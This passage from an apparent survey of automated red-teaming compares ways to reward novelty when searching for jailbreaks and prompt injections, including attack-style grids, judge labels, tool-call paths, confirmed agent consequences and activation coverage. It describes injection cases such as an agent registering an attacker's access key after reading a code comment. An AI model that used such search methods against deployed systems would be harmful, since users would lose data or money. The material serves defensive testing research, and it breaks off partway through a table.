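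The researchers then retrained the model on failures from one set of problems to repair it, and attacked it again on 54 others. The attacks succeeded on 8 of the 54 before retraining, and on 2 to 4, depending on the run, after retraining on the MAP-Elites archive. Retraining on attacks from a random search, on attacks from an exhaustive search, or on only the strongest attacks reduced the number to 2 each time. Retraining on ordinary material alone left it at 8. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came simply from training on attacks, and that the archive's variety added nothing.

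This result is limited because all 20 failures available for the repair were of the same type, so there was hardly any variety to benefit from. The grid was also small enough to search completely, with 45 attempts per problem for 25 cells. The experiment shows that organizing attacks in a grid doesn't automatically produce better training data, but it leaves open whether variety helps when a model has several separate weaknesses.

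Samvelyan and colleagues used a larger set of attacks but made no such comparison. They retrained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 attacks from 12 archives. The success rate of 300 attacks from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still reached 39%. Attacks from a separate run of the same search therefore made the repair look much more effective than it was. Because the researchers didn't also train a version on less varied attacks, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the grid.

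### Who assigns the labels

Rainbow Teaming does not check whether an attack uses the style assigned to it. Samvelyan and colleagues chose each attack's cell in advance partly to avoid using a classifier, since classifiers make mistakes. If the system asks for emotional manipulation and the language model writes another role-play, the role-play goes into the cell for emotional manipulation. One of the two final judges does check the harm category, counting an attack as successful only if the response violates the category assigned to the attack. On Llama 2 7B, 95% of attacks passed this check.

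Without the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. A coverage figure would not reveal this repetition. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that the categories overlap, so one prompt can fit several of them. The grid therefore relies on a wording measure to keep its prompts varied. *T-MAP* (2026), which fills a similar grid with attacks on AI agents, also warns that coverage "is not a definitive measure of true diversity" and reports variety in actions, wording and meaning separately.

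*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses judges to assign both labels, with GPT-4.1 judging style in the main experiments. The same judges set the reward and calculated the final scores, so the attackers could have learned to exploit their quirks. To test this, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The total harm score across the grid fell by 2% to 10%. There is little sign that the attackers had exploited GPT-4.1, because the score for GFlowNets fell by a similar 4% to 11% even though that method was never rewarded for style. But similar totals can hide disagreements about individual attacks. Both judges also had to choose one style from the same list, even for attacks that combine several, and no person checked their choices.

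Errors in the harm score affect the grid too. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, added harm category to the strategies and encodings and tested four generations of Google's Gemma models. The first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and reported that copyright attacks succeeded 100% of the time in every generation. The revised version, from November 2026, counts only non-refusals that the judge labels harmful, and the copyright figures drop to between 16% and 34%.

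Even those labels are uncertain. The judge was a small model, and a larger model confirmed only 34 (74%) of the 46 top-scoring responses that the small one had labelled harmful. The two judges' agreement on harm had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when one judge gives nearly every response the same label, as the small judge did in this sample, but the confirmation rate is also low. MAP-Elites makes such errors worse because each cell keeps its highest-scoring attack. An attack that produced a harmless but overrated response can therefore displace one that produced a real failure, and then stay in the cell.

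The same search can also produce very different grids by chance. In three runs against Gemma 4, copyright attacks succeeded 3%, 69% and 3% of the time. At least one run in the study left an entire harm category empty. Testers who compare models therefore need several runs on each model before they draw conclusions from an empty cell.

### What a fixed grid leaves out

A tactic that isn't on the list has no cell. A judge that must choose from the list will put the new tactic under the nearest heading, where it is kept only if it scores higher than the attack already there. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories are a limitation. The problem is serious for a novelty bonus because testers most want to find unfamiliar tactics.

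A cell can also contain several mechanisms. Suppose two role-play attacks about fraud exploit different weaknesses and score 0.9 and 0.8. The archive keeps only the higher-scoring attack, so the other weakness may remain after the developer repairs the one that attack exploits. Storing several attacks per cell helps a little. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* does this during training, but it ranks them by harm, so near-copies of the strongest attack can fill the cell.

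The opposite error is probably more common. If a target doesn't apply its safety training to role-play, that single weakness can fill the role-play cell for every harm category, and a tester could count it 10 or 14 times. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* gives each attacker whole styles because a style usually transfers easily from one harm category to another. Samvelyan and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why attacks from one category help to find attacks in the next. The methods depend on this transfer to search efficiently, but it also inflates the number of apparently different failures.

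Harm categories can still mark real differences. In Mitra's study of Gemma models, the same strategies and encodings succeeded against Gemma 4 in 2% of cybercrime cases and 53% of misinformation cases. This suggests that the model's protection varies by subject, so a fix for one category might not work for another. Part of the gap may come from the judge, since harm is harder to define for misinformation, and the runs varied widely. Reporting results by harm category is also useful because a developer may care much more about weapons than about copyright, but that doesn't make the categories a good basis for a novelty bonus.

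### Categories and the five example failures

Failures 1 and 2 use the same fictional framing to ask about the same topic, so they belong in the same cell, and failure 2 correctly earns no bonus for its new wording. This result depends on the judge labeling both failures consistently. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* lists role-play and hypotheticals as separate styles, and a judge could easily put one failure under each.

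Failure 3 uses the same framing for topic Y. If X and Y belong to different harm categories, the grid separates failure 3 from failures 1 and 2, which makes two false splits.

Failure 4 is a plain request in a rare language. If the list has an entry for unusual languages, the failure gets its own cell, as it should. Mitra's encodings include ciphers but no natural languages, so failure 4 would count as a direct request with no encoding. It would share a cell with ordinary English requests on the same topic, and the program would discard it if the archive already held a higher-scoring one.

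The judge decides which harm category failure 5 is counted in. If a certain kind of harmless answer confuses the judge, the attacker can trigger the same error once in every harm category.

If the labels are correct, rare languages have an entry, and failure 5 has its own cell, the full grid makes two of the three possible false splits and none of the seven possible false merges. Sorting these five failures by attack style alone would make no errors, so the harm categories cause both mistakes. This suggests calculating the novelty bonus from style and using harm categories only to organize the results. But the example favours this approach, because its main mechanism happens to match an item on the list of styles.

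### Growing the categories during the search

One reply to these criticisms is that the list doesn't have to be fixed. *EvoFlint* (2026) maintains an archive of strategies for multi-turn conversations, which contained 39 named strategies by the fifth generation. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* extracts skills from known attacks. A search can also group similar attacks as it finds them, without naming the groups.

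Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested this last approach. Their search sorts attacks into "species" and uses them to choose which attacks to combine and mutate next. They compared two measures of similarity: the distance between sentence embeddings, and a model's estimate of whether each of two texts implies the other.

They combined each measure with two rules for forming groups. Under the leader rule, an attack joins a group if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring member. Under the chain rule, it can join if it is close to any well-connected member. The chain rule can therefore put attacks A and C in the same group because both are close to B, even if A and C have little in common.

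To see whether the groups made sense, Shelar and Desell applied all four combinations to 3,139 attacks and checked how many members were on a different topic from the rest of their group. They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 attempts per run. The last two columns give the medians of those runs:

| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Off-topic members | Groups at the end | Harm score of best 50 attacks |
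|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |

With the chain rule, changing the similarity measure raised the share of off-topic members from 1.7% to 80.6%. The number of groups was a poor indicator of search quality, since the combination with only two groups tied for the highest harm score. Combinations with more groups didn't consistently have more variety among their best attacks either, and that variety declined in every combination. A search without groups scored 0.60. The runs differed so much that the chain rule's advantage over the leader rule could be due to chance.

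Letting the categories grow therefore removes the fixed list but requires choosing a similarity measure again. The embedding groups look best in the table because their members share a topic, which embeddings mainly detect. A group containing failures 1 and 3 would look worse because they differ in topic, even though one repair fixes both. A better test of grown categories would be to repair the target using one member of each group and count how many of the other members still succeed.

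## Difference in what the target model does

Testers can compare what attacks lead the target to do, instead of comparing the attacks' wording, meaning or style. If an attacker adds a paragraph about gardening to an old attack and the target gives the same harmful answer as before, the attacker earns no bonus, even though the attack's embedding has changed.

An outcome can mean several things:

- the content of the response, which testers usually compare through embeddings;
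- the harm, such as a leaked password or an unauthorized payment, which a judge or a program assigns to a category;
- the tools that an AI agent calls, such as functions that send email or delete files;
- the path, meaning the order in which the agent calls them.

Novelty in response content is measured as distance from the archive, while a harm, tool or path usually counts as new only if the archive doesn't already contain it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a very coarse version of the second approach, in which the search has to find at least one failure in a required share of six threat categories. Only the first failure in each category raises this score, so at least 41 of the 47 failures the search found added nothing to it.

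### The topic of the exchange

*RedTopic* compares attack and response together. It feeds both into Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained to classify harmful exchanges, and uses the resulting embedding φ to represent the topic. For an attack *x* and response *y*, novelty is the average distance to the *k* nearest pairs in the archive:

$$N_{\text{topic}}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{(x', y') \in \text{nearest } k} \cos\big(\phi(x, y),\ \phi(x', y')\big)$$

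Zhao and colleagues' nearest-neighbour bonus has the same form but uses a different encoder, a model that sorts exchanges by type of harm. This encoder should keep information about the type of harm and discard the phrasing.

The researchers checked this on jailbreaks built from templates, which are fixed texts with a slot for the harmful request. Averaged over three sets of each of the first two kinds, the diversity scores are:

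| Set of attacks | Wording | Sentence embeddings | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Only the topic score rose mainly with the number of topics. The sentence embeddings responded more to the template than to the topic, which seems to contradict *CoFiBreak*. The likely reason is that jailbreak templates are often long, so the template made up most of each text.

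The result depends heavily on the classifier. With another safety model, DuoGuard, the measure failed, scoring single-topic sets at 0.134 and many-topic sets at 0.127. Llama Guard did best of the three safety models on this test, which is partly why the researchers chose it.

They then compared existing attackers and found that topic diversity tends to fall as success rises. Against GPT-4o, Hong and colleagues' method succeeded 82% of the time with a topic diversity of 0.010, while ASTRAL, which works from a list of harmful topics, succeeded 7% of the time with a diversity of 0.137. These methods differ in many ways, and some don't fit the pattern. JailbreakV-28K, a collection of ready-made jailbreaks, succeeded less than 1% of the time with a diversity of only 0.029.

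Adding the topic bonus to DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues' attacker, gives a more controlled comparison. The bonus raised DiveR-CT's topic diversity from 0.017 to 0.048 and lowered its success rate from 80% to 48%. It had a similar effect on another attacker, CALM. Tava showed a comparable trade-off during training, though diversity there was measured in embeddings of the attacks alone.

RedTopic's attacker succeeded against GPT-4o 24% of the time with a diversity of 0.14. The researchers combine the two measures by adding up the topic distances of the successful attacks and dividing by the number of attempts. They describe the result as the number of topic-level vulnerabilities found in 100 attempts, and report about 50% more than earlier methods. But the score doesn't really count vulnerabilities, because many similar successes can score as high as a few varied ones. Per 100 attempts, 24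 successes with an average distance of 0.136 score about 3.3, and 80 successes with an average distance of 0.04 score 3.2, although those 80 may all be on the same topic.

Retraining gives better evidence. A small GPT-2 model retrained on RedTopic's attacks refused attacks from two outside collections 25% more often, on average, than one retrained on DiveR-CT's. But the two attackers differ in more than the topic bonus, so the bonus may explain only part of the gap.

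### New tools and new paths

For agents, testers can record actions directly. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) logs every tool call while searching for prompt injections. If an attack fails but makes the agent produce a new sequence of calls, the search keeps the attack and rewrites it later. The attack gets one rewrite for the new sequence, another if the agent used a tool for the first time, and another if the agent made a new transition from one tool to another.

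Suppose the archive holds two runs. In one, the agent read an email and sent a reply. In the other, it read an email and searched the user's files. A new attack makes the agent read an email, search the files and then send a message. The agent uses no new tool, but the step from searching to sending is new and so is the whole sequence, so the attack gets two rewrites. The agent may not have leaked anything yet, but it is closer to doing so, and a bonus given only for successful attacks would not reward that progress.

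Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the attacker's goals, and 59.6% when they switched off the feedback from tool calls. On the hardest goals, it achieved 43.3% with the feedback and 21.6% without it. The feedback clearly helped, but novelty may not account for all of the improvement, because the attacker also reads the log of tool calls when it rewrites a failed prompt.

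Comparing paths can also easily produce false splits. With ten tools and five calls, there are 100,000 possible sequences. VeriGrey's log includes the arguments of each call, so payments of $50 and $51 count as different actions. Agents also behave somewhat randomly, so the same attack can take a new path when the tester runs it again.

Counts of paths depend on how many tests or successes went into them. *T-MAP* counts the distinct tool sequences among an archive's successful attacks. The table below gives averages over five environments, with the number of successes worked out from the success rates:

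| Method | Successes out of 64 attacks | Distinct successful sequences | Cosine similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per cell | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Repeated attempts | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.52 |
| Refining each cell's attack | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.52 |
| Rewriting attacks from other cells | 20.8 | 12.8 | 0.52 |
| T-MAP | 37.0 | 21.8 | 0.47 |

The first four methods are equally varied when measured by prompt embeddings, but one found ten times as many distinct successful sequences as another. Most of that gap comes from how many attacks succeeded. T-MAP found 0.59 distinct sequences per successful attack, slightly fewer than the 0.62 of the method above it in the table.

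Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in *SIRAJ*. Their generator, which reads its earlier test cases before writing a new one, averaged 28.4 distinct paths for each combination of agent and risk category, compared with 5.8 for a fixed benchmark. When they reduced their set to the benchmark's size, the average fell to 6.6.

### Counting confirmed consequences

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) classifies each confirmed prompt injection by its consequence, the method of injection and the source, such as a calendar entry or an email. The system first lists the places where outsiders can put text that the agent will read and the tools the agent can use to change something. It then proposes a combination of consequence, method and source, writes the injection and an innocent-looking user request, and runs the agent. A failure counts only if a program confirms that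 the consequence occurred and the record of the run links it to the injected text.

One of ASPIRE's two search components looks for new consequences, and the other varies attacks that already work. The first component's instructions require a change in the world that earlier finds did not produce. They exclude old consequences with new names and mere calls to a new tool. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target, the first component alone found 81 distinct combinations, the second alone found 24, and the two together found 96.

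The 96 combinations contain only 43 different consequences. Two of the three labels describe the attack, so a tester interested only in outcomes should use the count of 43.

ASPIRE's attacks succeeded 52% of the time in AgentDojo's environments, while VeriGrey's succeeded less than 1% of the time against the same target. But ASPIRE also generated the user's requests, whereas VeriGrey's were fixed. In one published case, the user asks the agent to look for pending onboarding records and finish the remaining tasks, and the agent invites an outsider whose details an attacker had hidden in a channel's name. This failure is less clear-cut than it would be if the user had asked only for a summary.

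To measure how evenly the failures are spread, He and colleagues use two scores. If *pₖ* is the share of failures in category *k*, and there are *K* categories,

$$\text{Gini–Simpson} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 \qquad\quad \text{normalized entropy} = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

The Gini–Simpson score is the probability that two failures drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. Normalized entropy is 0 if all failures are in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly over all categories.

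Suppose three attackers each cause 100 failures, and the tester sorts them into five kinds of harm:

| Attacker | Leaks | Messages | Payments | Deletions | Changed permissions | Gini–Simpson | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.50** | 0.43 |
| B | 67 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| C | 67 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | **0.48** |

C differs from B only in having one failure of each rare kind in place of three unauthorized messages. This raises the entropy by 21% but the Gini–Simpson score by only 4%. A category with 1% of the failures adds 0.0001 to the sum of squares but 0.046 to the entropy. The Gini–Simpson score therefore depends mostly on the common categories, and it is highest for A. Rare harms count for more in the entropy, which is highest for C.

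Either score can serve as a bonus if the attacker is rewarded for how much a new failure raises it. A tester looking for rare harms should prefer entropy, but the entropy score depends on the list of categories. If the list contained only leaks and messages, attacker A would score 1.00 instead of 0.43.

ASPIRE's results are a good argument for measuring consequences. The normalized entropy of the consequences was 0.90 when the attacker was Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 when it was the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. For injection methods, the scores were 0.78 and 0.77. The smaller model varied its methods about as much but kept causing the same few harms, a form of mode collapse that a measure of attack style would have missed.

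### One defect with many harms, and one harm with many defects

Outcome measures make false splits when one defect has several consequences. In another of ASPIRE's cases, text in a comment on a software project led the agent to register an attacker's access key, which would have given the attacker lasting access to the user's private code. This case differs from the invitation to an outsider in consequence, method and source. But ASPIRE's diagnosis is much the same for both, that the agent treated data from an untrusted source as an instruction. If that is right, a single repair might stop both, and counting consequences would have recorded one defect twice.

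The diagnosis comes from a language model that read the record of each run, so it is a hypothesis about the cause. ASPIRE's tests with defences don't establish whether the failures share a cause. Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text as untrusted, reduced the number of combinations only from 96 to 89. This could mean that the failures have many causes, or that they share one that marking the text doesn't fix. ASPIRE also ran a new search against the defended agent, so some of the 89 combinations may not be among the original 96.

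False merges occur when different defects end in the same harmful act. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways an agent might email someone's social security number. In the first, the user asks it to send the number to a friend. In the second, the user asks it to deal with an incoming email, which requests the number. The harm and the final tool call are the same, but the fixes differ. The first case may not be a failure, but if it is, the fix is to warn the user. The fix for the second is to make the agent ignore instructions from strangers. A bonus based only on the harm would reward only whichever case the search found first. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by also recording whether the risk came from the user or the environment.

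*NeuronFuzz* (2026) points out that feedback from responses does little to distinguish prompts with the same outcome. T-MAP treats different attack styles that lead to the same tool sequence as superficial variations. That is often correct, but if an agent resists one of those styles after a repair but not another, the difference between them was real.

### Outcomes and the five example failures

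In failures 1 and 2, the target gives the same prohibited instructions on topic X, so this measure gives no reward for the rewording. In failure 3, the target gives instructions on topic Y, which counts as a new harm even though the same repair fixes it. Failure 4 counts as a repeat because the target gives the instructions on topic X again, even though the cause this time is the rare language.

If failure 5 has its own category, sorting by harm makes two of the three possible false splits and two of the seven possible false merges, the same as sorting by topic. If the judge mistakes the harmless answer for instructions on topic X, failure 5 joins failures 1, 2 and 4, and the number of false merges rises to five. Sorting by tool calls doesn't help here, because a chat assistant without tools makes none. All five failures would count as one, with seven false merges.

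Response embeddings might separate failure 4 from the first three if the target answers those as stories and the fourth as a plain list. But if embeddings are that sensitive to format, an attacker could also earn a bonus by asking for an old answer as a poem.

### Why testers might reward outcomes anyway

People who lose money or private data are harmed by what the agent did, whatever style of attack caused it. Outcomes also help a developer decide what to repair first. A defect that lets strangers send a message is a nuisance, but it is an emergency if it also lets them register an access key. A search that stopped at the message, treating the defect as already found, would not reveal how serious it was. Counting these outcomes as separate failures therefore has some value even though they share one defect, unlike counting a hundred rewordings of one attack separately.

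An attacker also can't earn a bonus for a new harm just by rewording the attack with synonyms, padding or translation, because the target has to do something different. This protection is strongest when a program checks the effect, for instance by looking for the payment in the bank's records. Such checks also prevent many errors like failure 5, because they don't rely on a judge who could misread a polite reply. The protection is weaker for text, where a judge has to decide both whether the answer is harmful and whether the harm is new.

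## Difference in the target model's internal activations

Two attacks can make a target give the same harmful answer for different reasons, and a measure of outcomes will count them as one failure. Testers might be able to distinguish the attacks by the target's activations, because these are the steps between the prompt and the answer. They can treat the activations as an embedding and reward prompts whose activations are far from those of other prompts. Or they can divide the network into units, such as single neurons, and reward prompts that activate units no earlier prompt has activated.

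### Which activations to read

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token in the prompt. A 50-token prompt therefore produces more than six million numbers, not counting intermediate results inside each layer. A tester has to decide which layers and tokens to read and, if that gives more than one vector, how to combine (pool) them.

The choice of layer affects what counts as different. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, clustered the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on four kinds of prompt: ordinary instructions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests that the model refuses, and harmful requests with an optimized string added to get past the refusal. In an early layer, both kinds of harmful request fell into one cluster. By the last layer they had separated, while the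 ordinary instructions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. This suggests that early activations mostly reflect what a prompt is about, and late ones how the model will respond. Measuring distance in the last layer may therefore give much the same result as comparing responses.

The measured difference also depends on which token the activations come from. In a chat model, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so of the prompt's tokens, only the last can reflect the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that this token distinguished jailbreaks from paraphrases best. Using tokens from the answer made the difference between the two smaller in the three larger models they tested.

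*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over all tokens instead. An average is less noisy, but it can hide a brief, strong activation. If a neuron has a value of 5 for one token out of 50 and 0 for the rest, its average is only 0.1. An attacker can also shift the average by adding irrelevant text to the prompt. If this doubles the prompt's length, half of the tokens in the average are padding.

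### Distance between activations as a reward

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large to write prompts that would make a target model, GPT-2 XL, produce toxic text. Both models are now of historical interest. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the target's text was toxic with a term based on how far apart the prompts in each training batch were in the target's own embeddings. The simplest version of such a term is a prompt's average cosine distance from the others in its batch.

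On average over two runs, 31% of the target's completions were toxic, compared with less than 1% of the text it wrote without a prompt. Without the distance term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the completions were toxic.

This collapse is odd because attackers usually converge on something that works. Casper and colleagues don't explain it. A different classifier measured toxicity at the end, so the repetitive prompts may have led to text that fooled only the classifier used in training.

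In a second experiment, the researchers tried to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3. OpenAI's interface didn't give access to the model's activations, so they measured distance with a separate text encoder. Without the distance term, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. Rewarding distance clearly helped, but this isn't evidence for measuring it with activations, and neither experiment compared activations with a separate encoder.

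Lack of access, the obstacle with GPT-3, still limits this approach. Testers can read a model's activations only if they have its weights or the developer supplies the numbers. A company can read the activations of its own models, but outside testers usually can't unless the weights are public. They could run the same attacks on an open model and read its activations instead, but the two models may fail on the same prompt for different reasons.

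Even with the distance term, the prompts stayed repetitive. Every published prompt begins with "Republicans" in one run against GPT-3 and with "Obama" in the other. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some mode collapse remained. Their reward compares prompts only within a batch, so it doesn't discourage the attacker from repeating earlier batches. An attacker that alternates between two prompts whose activations are at right angles to each other would earn a distance reward of about 0.5 in every batch.

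Hong and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline, say that it rewards variety in the target's responses, and that this is why its prompts were less varied than those of their own attacker. But the original paper states that the distances are between embeddings of the prompts, so their explanation doesn't fit the published method. If their code followed their description, they tested a different reward, and their results provide little evidence about activation distance. They are right, though, that the baseline can reward prompts the attacker has already tried many times.

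### Counting the units that a test set reaches

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run. Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017 and work on image classifiers, applies the same idea to a neural network. For a test set *T* and a network with *m* neurons,

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{1}{m}\,\Big|\Big\{k : \max_{x \in T} a_k(x) > t\Big\}\Big|$$

where *aₖ(x)* is the activation of neuron *k* for input *x*, and *t* is a threshold. A neuron counts as covered once any input pushes it above the threshold.

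Other criteria look at how neurons vary together. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to be high on the same inputs and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. A criterion called NLC adds up the sizes of all these covariances in a layer, and then adds up the layers:

$$\text{NLC}(T) = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{i,\,j}\big|\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, a_j)\big|$$

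Suppose a network has one layer of two neurons, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Activations of the attacks in the set | Neuron coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 50% | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 100% | 1.00 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 100% | 0.67 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) | 100% | 2.67 |

After two attacks, neuron coverage is complete, so later attacks earn no bonus. NLC can keep growing, but it falls when the third attack is in the middle. In general, a new input lowers a neuron's variance if its activation is within about one standard deviation of the mean. A bonus based on NLC would therefore penalize many new attacks and favour extreme ones. A variant, NLC+, skips inputs that would lower the score, but its score then depends on the order of the inputs.

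### Errors hardly differ from noise

Ren and colleagues tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but their models are several years old and small, the largest being Llama 2 7B. The criteria were neuron coverage, NLC, NLC+, three based on each neuron's usual range, and one based on causal links between neurons.

To see whether coverage responds to failures, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered them in two ways. In one set, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer the same. In the other, equally small changes such as "medicwne" for "medicine" made the answer wrong. They then added each set to the original texts and measured coverage again.

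The study's headline figure is that errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless noise did. One criterion counts the neurons that exceed their highest value on the training data. In decoder-only models, the design that most chatbots use, noise raised coverage on this criterion by 21.8 percentage points and errors by 22.6. Neuron coverage with a high threshold separated the two better in these models, rising by 1.9 points for noise and 4.1 for errors. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but a novelty bonus depends on their size. A bonus based on exceeding the usual range would reward a misspelling that changes nothing almost as much as one that causes an error.

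Coverage was better at detecting simple variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets that combined a small sample of those texts with many slightly altered copies. The criteria ranked the sets correctly in 44 of 56 cases, and most of the exceptions involved NLC, NLC+ or low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.25, the language model BERT reached 100% neuron coverage on all the sets. With a threshold of 0.75, it reached 83% on the varied texts and 66% on a set of the same size made mostly of copies. The criteria also scored sets with a better balance of categories higher in 30 of 33 cases.

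The researchers then used coverage to guide a search that altered texts at random and made further changes to those that increased coverage. Without this guidance, 15.89% of 10,000 altered texts caused errors. Neuron coverage raised this to 16.04%, each of two range-based criteria raised it to about 18%, and all three together raised it to 20.45%. Coverage can therefore help a search a little, even though errors are barely distinguishable from noise. But these errors are wrong classifications after small edits, and Ren and colleagues leave attacks such as prompt injection to future work.

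### Jailbreaks compared with paraphrases

Coverage looks more useful in Zhou and colleagues' study of jailbreaks. They measured it for 1,500 ordinary instructions, then again after adding 500 prompts of one type. In the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3.2% across four models when the added prompts were paraphrases of the instructions, 6.2% when they were plain harmful requests, and 15.2% when they were jailbreaks, nearly five times the rise for paraphrases.

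Not every criterion distinguished paraphrases from jailbreaks. The number of different patterns of most-active neurons rose by 33% for both, matching the increase from 1,500 to 2,000 prompts, because nearly every prompt had its own pattern. A bonus based on this count would reward nearly every new prompt, even a paraphrase.

The larger effect of jailbreaks may not be related to safety. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around, yet jailbreaks increased their coverage more than paraphrases did. Pythia had the largest increase of the four models, at 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful subjects activate different areas of knowledge, and that jailbreaks often use unusual templates and instructions. If so, a harmless prompt in an equally strange format might raise coverage just as much, but the study didn't include such prompts.

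Zhou and colleagues also tried using coverage to guide the writing of jailbreaks against Llama 2 7B Chat. They started with five prompts and had GPT-4 write ten variations of each in every round. One search kept the variation that increased coverage most, and another chose at random. By the fifth round, the guided search had 32 successes and the random one had 12. This is promising for finding failures, but the test was small, and they counted successes without checking how many weaknesses these exposed. Since coverage rises for prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the guided search may simply have selected the variations most typical of a jailbreak.

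### Coverage along safety-related directions

Most of what a language model computes has little to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions that do. They run the target on a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and read the activations in its middle layers. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep the top 64. For a new prompt *x*, the activation of direction *j* is

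$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\big(h(x) - \mu_0\big)$$

where *vⱼ* is the direction, *h(x)* is the prompt's activation vector and *μ₀* is the average over the calibration set. The simplest of RACC's six criteria is the share of the 64 directions that at least one test prompt activates above a threshold. Others count pairs of directions that a prompt activates together, or how many clusters of calibration prompts the tests reach.

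Wei and colleagues wanted a measure that rises for jailbreaks but not for paraphrases or harmless prompts. They started with plain harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added more prompts of different types. These are the average increases in coverage for three models with about 7 billion parameters, in percent. The neuron-level columns combine five older criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC:

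| Prompts added | SorryBench, neuron-level | SorryBench, RACC | ORBench, neuron-level | ORBench, RACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful prompts | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| Paraphrases | 7.8 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Harmless instructions | 21.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 2.7 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 | 17.9 |

The neuron-level criteria rose most for harmless instructions, which makes them poorly suited to this purpose. RACC rose little for harmless instructions and most for jailbreaks. When the researchers used RACC to choose prompts from a pool in which 70% of the attacks had failed, the first half of its selection contained 110 successful attacks from 37 harm categories. Selecting by the neuron-level criteria gave 89 from 33 categories.

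However, the directions mainly describe the subject of a request. Wei and colleagues matched five of the leading directions with deception, harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. This is expected, since plain harmful requests differ mostly in subject. In another test, 100 prompts from ten harm categories scored 52% higher than 100 prompts from two. RACC therefore resembles a grid of harm categories that doesn't need a judge to assign labels. It also shares the grid's main fault of rewarding the same trick again for every new subject.

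RACC is also less sensitive to anything missing from the calibration set. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two harm categories and tested it on two others, coverage was 25% lower than on the original two. They present this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, and it helps a tester who is checking a known list. In a novelty bonus, it works against the search, because the attacker gets a smaller reward for failures the tester didn't anticipate. The activations from 100 calibration prompts can also vary along at most 99 directions, out of several thousand in each layer. If a new attack shifts the activations at right angles to all the directions RACC keeps, the RACC score doesn't change.

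A high score doesn't guarantee a relevant prompt either. On one of the six criteria, the prompt that increased coverage most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

Both jailbreak studies checked coverage against paraphrases and known attack prompts, and Wei and colleagues also checked it against harm categories. Neither study repaired a model, so their results don't show whether attacks that reach different units need different fixes.

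### Activations and the five example failures

A model has to keep track of the subject, language and format of a text in order to continue it, so all of these affect its activations. The cause of a failure may account for only a small part of the distance between two prompts. Suppose the activations consist of just three numbers, for subject, language and fictional framing:

| Prompt | Subject | Language | Framing | Distance from failure 1 |
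|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 (fiction, topic X) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Failure 2 (the same, reworded) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Failure 3 (fiction, topic Y) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Failure 4 (rare language, topic X) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Failure 1 in a well-covered language | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |

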